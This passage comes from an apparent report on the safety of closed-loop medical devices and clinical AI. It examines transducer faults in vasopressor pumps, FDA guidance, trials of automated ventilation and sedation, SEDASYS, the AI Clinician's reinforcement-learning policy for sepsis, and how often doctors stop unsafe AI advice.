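The cuff is the most practical automatic check, but it has its own errors. Zamith and colleagues suggest investigating when the two methods differ by more than 10 mmHg. An accurate cuff would show 50 against the monitor's 65, which is enough to prompt a check. But they cite a study in which cuffs read 13 mmHg too high on average when patients' blood pressure was low. Such a cuff would show 63, and the difference of 2 would not prompt a check. Another study found that cuffs read about 6 mmHg too low in patients with sepsis, which would make the monitor's error easier to catch.

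The comparison would also set off many alarms that have other causes. In a group of septic patients on vasopressors, 21% had a gap of at least 10 mmHg that would have changed their treatment.

Checking the transducer's height is more reliable, provided that staff know where it belongs. *INPRESS*, a survey about invasive pressure monitoring, found that only 33% of respondents could identify the body landmark used to position the transducer for a patient lying flat (54% of the more experienced respondents and 30% of the rest). A hospital that relies on nurses to catch this error would need to train and test them first.

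A sensor could also measure the height. *Errors in pressure measurements due to changes in pressure transducer levels* describes a study that did this continuously during heart surgery and analysed data from 22 patients. The height error was at least 3 mmHg in 46% of the readings and at least 5 mmHg in 18.7%. The study was small and its results may not apply to an ICU bed, but they suggest that smaller versions of the invented error are common.

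### What the pump should do after it detects a fault

Suppose an accurate cuff reading shows that the pump's sensor is wrong, after the pump has already cut the drug from 10 millilitres an hour to 6. Because its sensor is unreliable, the pump has to leave closed-loop control. The result depends on which fallback mode it uses.

| Fallback mode | Result in this case | Where it works better |
|---|---|---|
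| Hold the last rate | Her pressure stays near 50, because the last rate is already too low. | A sensor cable comes loose while the patient is stable. |
| Use a preset rate | A rate of 9, which a nurse set for this patient an hour ago, restores most of the pressure. A factory setting could be far too high or too low. | Staff review the preset rate as the patient changes. |
| Stop the drug | Her pressure falls further within minutes. | Overdose is the main danger and the patient can manage without the treatment for a while. |
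| Call a clinician | A nurse can correct the transducer and set the rate, but the pump has to do something until she arrives. | Every case, in combination with one of the other modes. |

Stopping a norepinephrine infusion is dangerous because the body removes the drug quickly. Freebairn and Hollander (2019), in *Incidence of hypotension according to the discontinuation order of vasopressors*, give its half-life as 2 to 6.8 minutes. A nurse busy with another patient could easily take ten minutes to respond, and by then between 3% and 36% of the drug would remain in the blood.

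In the French syringe study, Cour and colleagues recorded large changes in blood pressure after small disturbances in flow. Most of these changes were rises, but the falls had a median of 21 mmHg, enough to take a patient from 65 to 44. The researchers attributed no cardiac arrests to the changes. Stopping the flow completely would be a much larger disturbance than switching between two running pumps.

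For the slipped transducer, a better fallback would be to return to the average rate from before the reading jumped and call the nurse. The pump would need to record its recent rates and estimate when the fault began. This can go wrong too, because a rate that was right half an hour ago may be too high for a patient who really has improved. The nurse also needs to know which mode the pump is in and how much drug it has given. (How to hand control to staff is the subject of the section on an autonomous infusion pump.)

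INTELLiVENT-ASV has a similar fallback. As it gradually reduces support so that a patient can breathe alone, it monitors the patient's breathing, oxygen and circulation. If they deteriorate, it restores the previous level of support, as The Bottom Line describes. This is usually safer than switching off, because a patient who can't breathe unaided may die within minutes.

Fallback modes help only after the machine has detected a problem. If nobody takes a cuff reading, the pump in the example stays in closed-loop control and keeps the patient's pressure at 50.

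### What FDA's 2023 guidance asks for

FDA's September 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control recommends that manufacturers consider limits on the dose, on how fast the dose changes and on the total amount over time. The total should include drug that the patient has received but not yet responded to, so that a pump does not add more simply because the first dose has not had time to work. A lower limit can matter as much as an upper one. For example, a machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in air.

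A limit on how fast the pump may cut the drug would also have helped the woman with the slipped transducer. If the pump could reduce the rate by only 5% every ten minutes, it would take about 100 minutes to go from 10 millilitres an hour to 6, and a nurse might check the transducer in that time. The limit would also slow correction when a patient's blood pressure really is too high, so a designer might allow faster cuts at dangerously high readings.

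A loop that works well can hide a patient's decline. If the woman started to bleed internally, the pump would raise the dose and hold her pressure at 65, so the low-pressure alarm would not sound. Without the loop, a nurse would notice the alarm or the need for more drug. FDA therefore recommends displaying the current and past dose, with alarms if necessary, and warning staff when the pump has been at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

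Two loops on one patient can interfere with each other. Anaesthetics lower blood pressure, so a loop that deepens anaesthesia makes a separate blood-pressure loop compensate more. Such combinations already exist in research. In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, researchers randomised 79 surgical patients to receive fluids automatically or manually, while a robotic system controlled drugs for sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation. The FDA asks manufacturers to study interactions between loops that staff may use together.

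The guidance describes several stages of testing. Engineers can simulate the whole system on a computer, including thousands of virtual patients with different sensitivities. They can then connect the real pump to a simulated patient, which exposes delays and hardware faults that simulation alone would miss. For example, they could test for the slipped transducer by adding 15 mmHg to the simulated signal and recording what the pump does. Animal and clinical studies may follow.

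FDA generally expects the simulated patient in the final tests to differ from the simpler one engineers used to design the controller. If they were the same, a wrong assumption about how patients respond would affect both the design and the test. Manufacturers should also compare the simulation with data they did not use to build it.

The guidance covers the human weaknesses described earlier: automation bias, complacency (checking a reliable machine less often) and loss of skill. FDA suggests that training let staff experience such failures in simulation, including alarms that do not sound.

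It also calls for manufacturers to provide test results if they rely on instructions that tell staff to notice an unsafe condition and step in. The results should show that this adequately controls the risk. The poor results in *INPRESS* suggest that a warning in the manual would not be enough for the slipped transducer.

The guidance is thorough about what can go wrong, but it rarely says how good a device has to be. It sets no general limit on how long a nurse may take to respond, does not prescribe a fallback mode for each treatment, and gives no specific recommendations for clinical studies. Some of this is unavoidable, because the right numbers for insulin would be wrong for a ventilator. It leaves the manufacturer to justify each choice. (The agency's separate guidance on safety cases for infusion pumps comes up in the section on American, British and European rules.)

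### A large trial of automated ventilation

The best evidence on whether a closed loop helps patients comes from the ACTiVE trial, reported in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026). Between October 2020 and June 2025, seven ICUs in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults within an hour of the start of ventilation. The researchers randomly assigned 1,514 patients to closed-loop ventilation with INTELLiVENT-ASV or to conventional ventilation that staff adjusted under a protocol. They analysed 1,201 of them because, according to The Bottom Line, they could not obtain written consent for the others.

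The main measure was ventilator-free days, the number of days in the first 28 on which a patient was alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with automation and 16.3 without it. The odds ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06), so the trial found no clear difference. Deaths within 28 days were also similar, at 37.2% with automation and 36.5% without it.

Automation improved the quality of ventilation on a composite score, but only 13% of patients had data for that score. Fewer patients in the automated group needed rescue treatments, mainly being turned face down (14.4% against 20.3%). That difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons.

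One explanation is that the comparison group received very good care. Staff followed a lung-protective protocol and checked at least three times a day whether a patient was ready to breathe with less help. Automation might do more in a hospital with fewer trained staff, but ACTiVE did not test this. ACTiVE was designed to detect a difference of 1.5 ventilator-free days, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

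The Bottom Line concludes that the ACTiVE trial establishes the safety of automated ventilation, which seems too strong. The confidence interval for the relative risk of death over 28 days runs from a 14% reduction to a 25% increase. The trial also excluded patients with unreliable pulse oximeter readings. This was a sensible way to protect them, but it left one of the main ways the loop could fail untested. Even if none of the 602 patients in the automated group had a dangerous control fault, the trial would support only the claim that such faults affect fewer than about 1 patient in 200. ACTiVE is reassuring about ordinary use in well-staffed ICUs, but a safety case would need other evidence about rare faults.

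### Trials of blood-pressure and anaesthesia control

There is much less evidence on closed-loop vasopressors. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues reviewed six trials with 215 patients in total. Pooling the trials that reported each measure gave the following results.

| Measure | Closed loop compared with manual control | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time within the target pressure range | 34 percentage points more | 20 to 47 more |
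| Time with low blood pressure | 18 percentage points less | 8 to 29 less |
| Risk of major adverse events | 0.73 times as high | 0.15 to 3.44 times |

An extra 34 percentage points is about 40 more minutes within the target range over two hours. The trials varied a lot in their targets and methods, so the average is uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. We can conclude almost nothing about adverse events, because the result is consistent with anything from a large reduction to a tripling of the risk. None of the trials that reported length of stay in intensive care found a significant difference.

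Most of the patients were having surgery or recovering from it, and several trials observed them for only two to four hours. The one trial in septic shock, from 2008, had 39 patients and tested a fuzzy-logic controller that withdrew norepinephrine as they recovered. The trial did not report time within a target range, so it does not contribute to the pooled result. There is little direct evidence for a patient like the woman in the example, who may need the drug for days.

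The reviewers judged the risk of measurement bias to be low. For most of the trials, their reason was that a machine recorded the pressure. Automatic recording prevents staff from slanting the results, but it does not correct the error from a badly placed transducer. If a trial used the same transducer to control the pump and to measure its performance, the woman's pump would get a perfect score for holding her pressure at 65 when it was actually 50.

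Anaesthesia trials have found smaller improvements of the same kind. In *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index-guided closed-loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, researchers at three centres randomised 120 children to automatic or manual control of propofol, an anaesthetic. The machine estimated the depth of anaesthesia from brain activity. Anaesthesia was at the intended depth for 79.9% of the main phase with automatic control and 73.6% with manual control.

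In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025) tested an automatic system for giving remifentanil, a painkiller, in 52 adults having burn surgery at one French hospital. The system followed expert rules and used a monitor that estimates the body's response to pain. According to *Heart rate variability analysis for the prediction of pre-arousal*, which reused the trial's data, the system significantly reduced the amount of remifentanil patients received. Using less of the drug helps only if patients remain comfortable and have fewer side effects.

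Better control of a measured value may not help patients if the target is wrong for them or if brief departures from it do little harm. There may also be a real benefit that is too small for these trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 37% to 34%, a trial would need about 8,000 patients, far more than ACTiVE had. The current results support claims about precision, but they don't support a manufacturer's claim that a vasopressor loop saves lives.

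### SEDASYS, approved with restrictions and then withdrawn

Johnson & Johnson's SEDASYS gave patients propofol for examinations of the bowel and stomach. It monitored their vital signs and adjusted the dose, so that a doctor or nurse could sedate them without an anaesthesia professional in the room. Stopping the infusion is a sensible fallback here, since the patient can have the examination another day. But propofol can slow or stop breathing, so someone may still have to help the patient breathe until the drug wears off.

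An advisory panel voted to approve Sedasys in May 2009, but FDA refused the application and the company appealed (AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*). The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal. It objected to a lack of safety data and to limits on how the machine measured oxygen and carbon dioxide, and warned that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness (Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*). The society's members stood to lose work to the machine, but the last objection is valid because a machine that only controls the drug cannot rescue a patient who stops breathing.

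FDA approved SEDASYS in May 2013 for healthy patients having these routine procedures. Imaging Technology News (2013) reported that the company would supply it only where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available, and that staff using it needed training in how propofol affects the heart and breathing. The company also had to run two studies after approval. The studies would record how staff responded to alarms and how often anaesthesia professionals had to step in, so FDA could decide whether to lift the restriction, according to Innolitics' *SEDASYS COMPUTER-ASSISTED PERSONALIZED SEDATION SYSTEM*.

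Gizmodo Australia reported that only four hospitals were using the machine by mid-2015. In May 2015 its maker began a recall because disinfectants not covered by the approved instructions had damaged the plastic of the control unit, and FDA placed the recall in its most serious class (ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*). Testing the control algorithm would not have revealed this fault, which came from how hospitals cleaned the machine.

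Johnson & Johnson withdrew SEDASYS from sale in March 2016. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) attributed this to poor sales and resistance from doctors and nurses, and the company said it wanted to invest elsewhere. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) put the cost of sedation at $150 to $200 with the machine, against $2,000 with an anaesthesiologist. But a hospital that still had to keep an anaesthesia professional immediately available could not have saved the whole difference, so the safety restriction probably weakened the commercial case. Because so few hospitals used SEDASYS, they also gained little experience for judging whether patients still needed a professional immediately available.

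## The AI Clinician, a learned policy for treating sepsis

A closed-loop vasopressor pump adjusts doses to reach a blood pressure that a doctor has chosen. The AI Clinician, a learned research system from Imperial College London, is designed to estimate which doses give a patient with sepsis the best chance of survival. It advises doctors and does not control a pump. Researchers have tested its safety on patient records and doctors' responses to similar advice in a simulated ward.

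### Learning doses from old records

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error, which would be unacceptable with real patients. Medical researchers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns only from records of past decisions. The AI Clinician's records came from 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions between 2001 and 2012. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes the main parts of the design:

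- **States.** The developers cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar measurements.
- **Actions.** Five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressor give 25 possible combinations.
- **Reward.** The program receives a positive score if the patient is alive 90 days after admission and a negative score if the patient has died.

The program uses the records to estimate how patients in each state fared after each action. For each of the 750 states, it then picks the action with the highest expected reward. These choices form a policy, a rule that recommends one combination of doses for each state.

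The developers rewarded the program for patient survival rather than for keeping blood pressure above 65 mmHg, because better short-term measurements can come with worse long-term survival, as Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The trials of closed-loop pumps give this choice some support, since the pumps improved control of blood pressure but were not shown to improve recovery. The drawback is that the program gets only one signal, months later, for a whole series of decisions.

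In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. In a separate group of patients, deaths were lowest where the doctors' doses happened to match the policy's. The policy tended to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. The developers described the work as a proof of concept, and in their 2019 reply to critics they wrote that the policy was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

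### Why old records are a weak test

Records contain few examples of unusual doses. Suppose that 40% of patients in a very sick state survive whatever dose they receive. The survival rate among 1,000 patients who received the same dose will be close to 40%, but among only five patients it will be 80% or higher about 9% of the time, by luck. If ten doses are that rare, at least one of them will look this good about 60% of the time, and a program that picks the highest estimate will recommend it. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a 2019 critique that raised this problem for severely ill patients, whose usual treatments all have poor results.

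The developers tried to prevent this by removing rarely used actions from the program's choices. Doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, but 5% of the time or less in the other 237.

Sicker patients also receive more treatment, so high doses can look harmful and low doses can look safe. Jeter and colleagues estimated the value of a policy that gives nobody any fluid or vasopressor, and in most of their runs it scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate excludes every patient who received either treatment, so it counts only the healthiest. They added that this effect cannot explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors do. They thus answered the charge that the program merely favours doing nothing, but they also confirmed that the method can rate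 an absurd policy above real doctors, so a high score alone is weak evidence.

This method, off-policy evaluation, uses records of other people's decisions to estimate how a new policy would perform. One common form gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. The strictest version counts only patients whose doctors matched the policy at every step. The patients' records averaged about 14 steps. If doctors had an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, only one record in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, would match throughout. That is about one person in a database of 17,083 patients. Practical versions are less strict, but their estimates can still depend on a small fraction of the data.

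*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports a severe case of this problem with a learned policy for stroke drugs, in a registry of 129,000 patients. Reweighting left an effective sample of only 0.21%, so the researchers relied mainly on another evaluation method. That method showed a small, barely significant improvement (*p* = 0.048), and adding an intermediate reward made the evidence look far stronger (*p* = 0.0002). The title attributes the apparent improvement to confounding, meaning differences between patients distorted the comparison between treatments.

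Komorowski and colleagues checked their model by generating 2.5 million simulated patient courses, in which patients received the doses that doctors usually gave. The model predicted that 22.47% of patients would die, and 22.5% actually did. The close match is good evidence that the model reproduces past care, but it does not test the new doses that the AI Clinician recommends.

Doctors may also know things that aren't in the records, such as how a patient looks or what the family has said. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) concludes that a doctor with better information would probably achieve better results than the AI, even if the doctor's estimated value were lower.

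The four-hour blocks can also obscure the order of events. Suppose the septic woman's pressure falls at nine o'clock and a nurse raises her vasopressor at ten. If both events land in one block, the program may treat the fall as having followed the higher dose. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of such blocks on 30 virtual patients with diabetes. Every program trained on four-hour blocks controlled blood sugar worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from. Retrospective evaluation did not reveal the failure and predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the programs achieved.

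Insulin differs from vasopressors, and the simulator may exaggerate the effect because it is simpler than a real patient. In sepsis, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) found that steps of one or two hours gave the best results overall, although it too relied on records. Komorowski and colleagues had already acknowledged that four-hour steps were coarse.

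### Turning four hazards into tests

Even if nobody can say which dose is best, people may be able to identify doses that are clearly dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) took this approach with the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team included safety engineers from the University of York and several of the AI Clinician's developers.

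They followed a method called Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Engineers using AMLAS start with the hazards of the whole system in its setting, then derive requirements that the learned component must meet. They test the component against those requirements, change it where it fails, and retest it. Each requirement traces back to a hazard, so a reviewer can see why it is there and ask what is missing.

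The team chose hazards by considering how a patient could receive too much or too little of each drug. They used expert opinion and published research to turn each hazard into a rule that a computer could check against the records, which contained 984,269 decision points. Two of the rules use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

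| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dose that breaks the rule | Decision points with this condition | How often doctors gave that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: low pressure left untreated | Mean pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B: too much vasopressor | Mean pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor level (above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
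| C: too little fluid | Mean pressure at most 55 mmHg and central venous pressure at most 5 mmHg | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D: too much fluid | Mean pressure at least 75 mmHg, central venous pressure at least 15 mmHg and more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid level (above 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The team then compared the original AI Clinician's recommendations with the doctors' actions at the same decision points. They repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds for low and high blood pressure, because experts disagree about where to set them. The program broke rules A, B and D significantly less often than the doctors. For rule C, which applied to very few cases, the difference was not statistically significant. The statistical test probably overstated the certainty of these results, because it treated every decision as independent although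 many came from the same patient.

The original reward depended only on survival, so the team next added a 30-point penalty for each decision in the records that broke one of the rules. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to alter the policy. They then retrained the program on the records with the new reward.

| Who chose the doses | Decisions that broke a rule | Share of all decision points | Estimated value of the policy |
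|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 99.5 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 90 |

The retrained program therefore broke the rules 12% less often than the doctors and 6% less often than the original. The doctors' total is uncertain, because the counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. The retrained program recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly because the penalty discouraged it from leaving low blood pressure untreated.

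Festor and colleagues conclude that they improved safety while largely maintaining performance. The safety claim is well supported for the four rules, but the performance claim depends on off-policy evaluation, which has the weaknesses described above. The performance scores are also hard to compare because the retrained program's score includes penalties that the other two leave out.

A penalty discourages dangerous recommendations but does not forbid them, and 18,929 remained. One possible reason is that a state can contain patients on both sides of a threshold. If the program gives the same advice for a pressure of 53 as for 57, it cannot follow rule A exactly.

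An interlock could block all of these recommendations, because each rule only has to check a few readings and a dose. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of simple check instead of adjusting a suspect model and then trusting it. Retraining would still be useful, because the interlock would then have to step in less often.

Such an interlock would not help the woman with the slipped transducer, because rule A does not apply to a reading of 65 mmHg. Staff would also need a way to bypass it, for example when doctors deliberately raise blood pressure in a patient with bleeding around the brain to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries.

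### What the four rules leave out

The four conditions in the first table cover at most 158,028 decision points, or 16% of the total. For the rest, the study does not test whether a recommendation was dangerous. Where a rule does apply, it flags only an extreme dose. A patient with a mean pressure of 100 mmHg could receive a vasopressor dose just below the highest level without breaking rule B.

Festor and colleagues name other hazards that a finished product would have to address, such as giving large amounts of fluid to someone with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. They present their method as one that developers can repeat with more rules. That is a real strength, but each new rule requires experts to think of the hazard and the records to contain the measurements that reveal it. (Hazards in the ward around a device, such as a poor handover between staff, come up with the autonomous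 infusion pump.)

The comparison with doctors also overstates the AI's advantage. Doctors who left low blood pressure untreated tended to do so when patients were less ill by other measures, which may have been sensible. Some patients were probably near the end of life and no longer receiving full treatment, although the team tried to exclude them. The count of doctors' unsafe decisions therefore includes some that harmed nobody, so a 12% reduction in broken rules does not mean 12% fewer injuries.

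The team counted broken rules in the same records it had used for training, so the result may not hold for new patients, especially since the newest records date from 2012. Each recommendation was also for a patient whose earlier doses doctors had chosen. If the program had chosen those doses too, the patient might have reached a condition that is rare in the records.

Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions. They also left out the parts of AMLAS that cover managing the training data and testing in actual use. In a safety case, their study could support a claim that the retrained program recommends four kinds of dangerous dose less often than doctors did in one set of old records, but not a claim that patients treated with the program's help would be safer.

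Hospital studies are meant to fill some of this gap. The UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run the program in "shadow mode" in two National Health Service (NHS) trusts, without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. An ethics committee gave its opinion on the plan in January 2022. A follow-up study would put the program on bedside computers in four ICUs, with an estimated 64 participants, including both patients and doctors. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a 2026 copy of the registry entry, lists that study as not yet enrolling. The study would test whether real-time use is feasible, in preparation for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes.

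The AI Clinician is typical in this respect. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Only three tested their programs in a prospective trial with people, and 45 relied entirely on past records.

### How often doctors stop unsafe advice

Developers can cite a doctor's review as a safeguard against flawed recommendations, but its strength depends on how much the advice sways the doctor. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for patients described on a computer screen. Each doctor saw the AI's suggestion for only some of the patients. With the suggestion, fluid doses differed by an average of 90 mL an hour from the doses that doctors chose for the same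 patients without it. The advice influenced prescriptions, but the experiment did not test whether doctors could recognise dangerous advice.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They placed 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses for the next hour. The doctor then saw a recommendation on a screen, chose again, and said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

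The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so the results describe the doctors, not the AI Clinician. Each doctor received six recommendations. Four were safe, and two called for extreme underdosing or overdosing, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The study's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that includes cases where the doctor did not stop the recommendation and asked for a senior opinion instead. Including these cases assumes that the senior doctor would have been available and would have rejected the recommendation.

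The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, letting through about one in six, whereas the interlock in the isolation-room example failed once in 1,000 demands. Human review in this experiment was therefore a useful but weak barrier, and the doctors would probably perform worse on a ward. In the experiment, they had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively on patients. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could have inflated the stopping rate.

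A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, which gave doctors reason to stay alert. In real use the share might be closer to the retrained AI Clinician's 1.9%. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 17 of those 20 and 284 safe ones, or roughly 17 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Over months, they might well start to accept advice more readily, which is the automation bias that the FDA warns about in closed-loop devices.

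How often clinicians reject incorrect AI advice also varies greatly between tasks. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which 50 general practitioners received incorrect AI advice on a skin problem, and only 10% disagreed with it. A safety case therefore cannot apply a rejection rate from one setting to another.

The simulation also left out measurement errors that would mislead both the doctor and the AI. The mannequin's monitor and chart were correct, so a careful doctor could see that the advice did not fit the patient. If a slipped transducer had given both the same false blood pressure, the recommended dose would have looked reasonable. A doctor can examine the patient, so human review is partly independent of the AI, but doctors and the AI often rely on the same measurements.

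### Whether explanations help

Developers often propose explanations to help doctors detect bad advice. In the 2023 experiment, every doctor also treated some patients with an on-screen explanation that listed the measurements that had most influenced the recommendation. In those cases, fluid doses changed by 85 mL an hour, about the same as with the recommendation alone. How closely doctors followed the advice was unrelated to how useful they said the explanations were.

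In the simulated ward, 19 of the 38 doctors wore glasses that successfully tracked their gaze. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report that doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Doctors fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. They also didn't look back at the monitor or the chart significantly more often when the advice was unsafe.

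These results make it doubtful that the explanations led doctors to reject unsafe advice, but they do not rule it out. The sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Every recommendation also came with all four types of explanation, so nobody knows how many unsafe recommendations the doctors would have rejected without explanations.

An explanation may also not accurately describe how a program reached its choice. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a newer program that writes its rationale only after selecting the treatment. This keeps the text from influencing the dose, but a doctor learns little from a convincing rationale about whether the selection was sound.

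### When the advice is meant to be unusual

A program like the AI Clinician can improve on ordinary care only by sometimes recommending doses that doctors would not have chosen. Doctors who reject every unfamiliar dose will block its improvements along with its errors, but if they learn to trust unfamiliar doses, they will let more errors through. Some of the safe recommendations that doctors stopped in the simulation may have been reasonable alternatives, since even doctors with identical information prescribed very different doses. Better evidence about which recommendations help patients would make this tradeoff easier, but it has to come from trials, because a doctor treating a patient cannot see what the other dose would have done.

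A second opinion is a partial remedy. Junior doctors asked for senior help in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, and requests were more common after unsafe advice. But colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept unsafe advice. The researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation, and two junior doctors who had stopped the recommendation then accepted it. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors might use some of these tools only when they can reach a senior colleague. A hospital that relies on this check would have to make a senior colleague available at night too, and measure how long they take to answer.

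## An autonomous infusion pump in intensive care, and the handover to staff

The AI Clinician leaves every dose to a doctor. If a pump sets doses by itself, staff step in less often, but when they do, they have to act quickly and may not have been watching the pump closely. The SAM project studied this problem in the ICU of a hospital in the English Midlands and published its final report in February 2022. A partnership between the University of York and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, funded the project. The team analysed scenarios and interviewed people about an imagined AI-based pump. It never ran such a pump on a patient, so its results describe hazards and expectations but don't measure how well a device performs.

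### One task at three levels of automation

The project's main example is giving insulin to a 68-year-old patient who has diabetes and sepsis caused by pneumonia. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, explain that the team chose insulin because most people understand blood sugar and the clinical protocol is fairly simple. They describe the task at three levels.

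| Level | Before the infusion | During the infusion |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A nurse checks about 70 pieces of information, programs the pump and starts it. | The nurse reviews blood-sugar results and changes the rate under the protocol. |
| Automated | Barcodes identify the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe. The pump then programs itself without a final human confirmation. | The system asks the nurse to intervene only if known factors, such as steroids, could make the protocol ineffective. |
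| Autonomous | The system also chooses the protocol. | The pump adjusts the rate from continuous blood-sugar readings and adapts to the patient within preset limits. |

The autonomous version acts directly on the patient, which is the highest of the three levels of AI control. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a research centre at York, says on its website that the team focused more on the clinical system than on the technology. The team used three methods that all suit the insulin task.

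### How the work varies from day to day

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes how people do a job in practice, including adjustments that are missing from written procedures. Analysts divide the work into functions, such as "prepare the infusion". For each function, they record what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it needs, what controls it and how much time it has. They then examine how variation in one function affects the others.

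Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, built a 38-function model of the ICU's infusions. They held workshops roughly once a month from September 2018 to May 2019 and walked through the process twice. The clinicians on the team described their own work, so the model reflects what a few experienced people reported and does not show how often anything happened.

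In an emergency, a doctor may give a verbal order and write the prescription later. If an insulin pump's safety check requires an electronic prescription before the pump can start, the check would delay an urgent drug.

Patients may also need more drugs than their lines can deliver at once, so the nurse decides which can wait. A sudden rise in blood sugar makes insulin more urgent, but a pump that controls only insulin has no basis for choosing which other drug to delay.

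Staff sometimes disconnect all but the most critical infusions to take a patient for a scan. If the pump recorded insulin as delivered while the line was disconnected, it would misread the resulting rise in blood sugar and might give too much insulin afterwards.

Furniss and colleagues treated such variation as neither good nor bad. They left out ordinary errors, such as skipping a step or doing the right thing to the wrong object, because they wanted to understand how staff cope with conflicting demands.

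### Errors at each step, and barriers around a hazard

The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) covers those ordinary errors. Analysts list the steps of a task and check each step against a list of error types. They record the consequence of each credible error, whether a later step would reveal it, and how to prevent it. A hypothetical analysis of the autonomous pump might include these entries.

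| Step | Credible error | Consequence | Later chance to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the syringe | The nurse scans the insulin but loads a different syringe. | The wrong drug runs at a rate meant for insulin. | A second nurse compares the syringe with the screen. |
| Connect the line | The nurse leaves a clamp closed. | No insulin arrives, blood sugar rises and the pump raises the rate. | The pump's pressure alarm sounds. |
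| Restart after a scan | The nurse leaves the pump in manual mode. | The rate stays fixed while staff believe that it is adapting. | A nurse notices the mode on the display. |

The project's third method was SMART, an NHS Digital approach that relies on bow-tie analysis. A bow-tie diagram has one hazard in the middle, its causes and the barriers against them on the left, and the possible harms and the barriers that limit them on the right.

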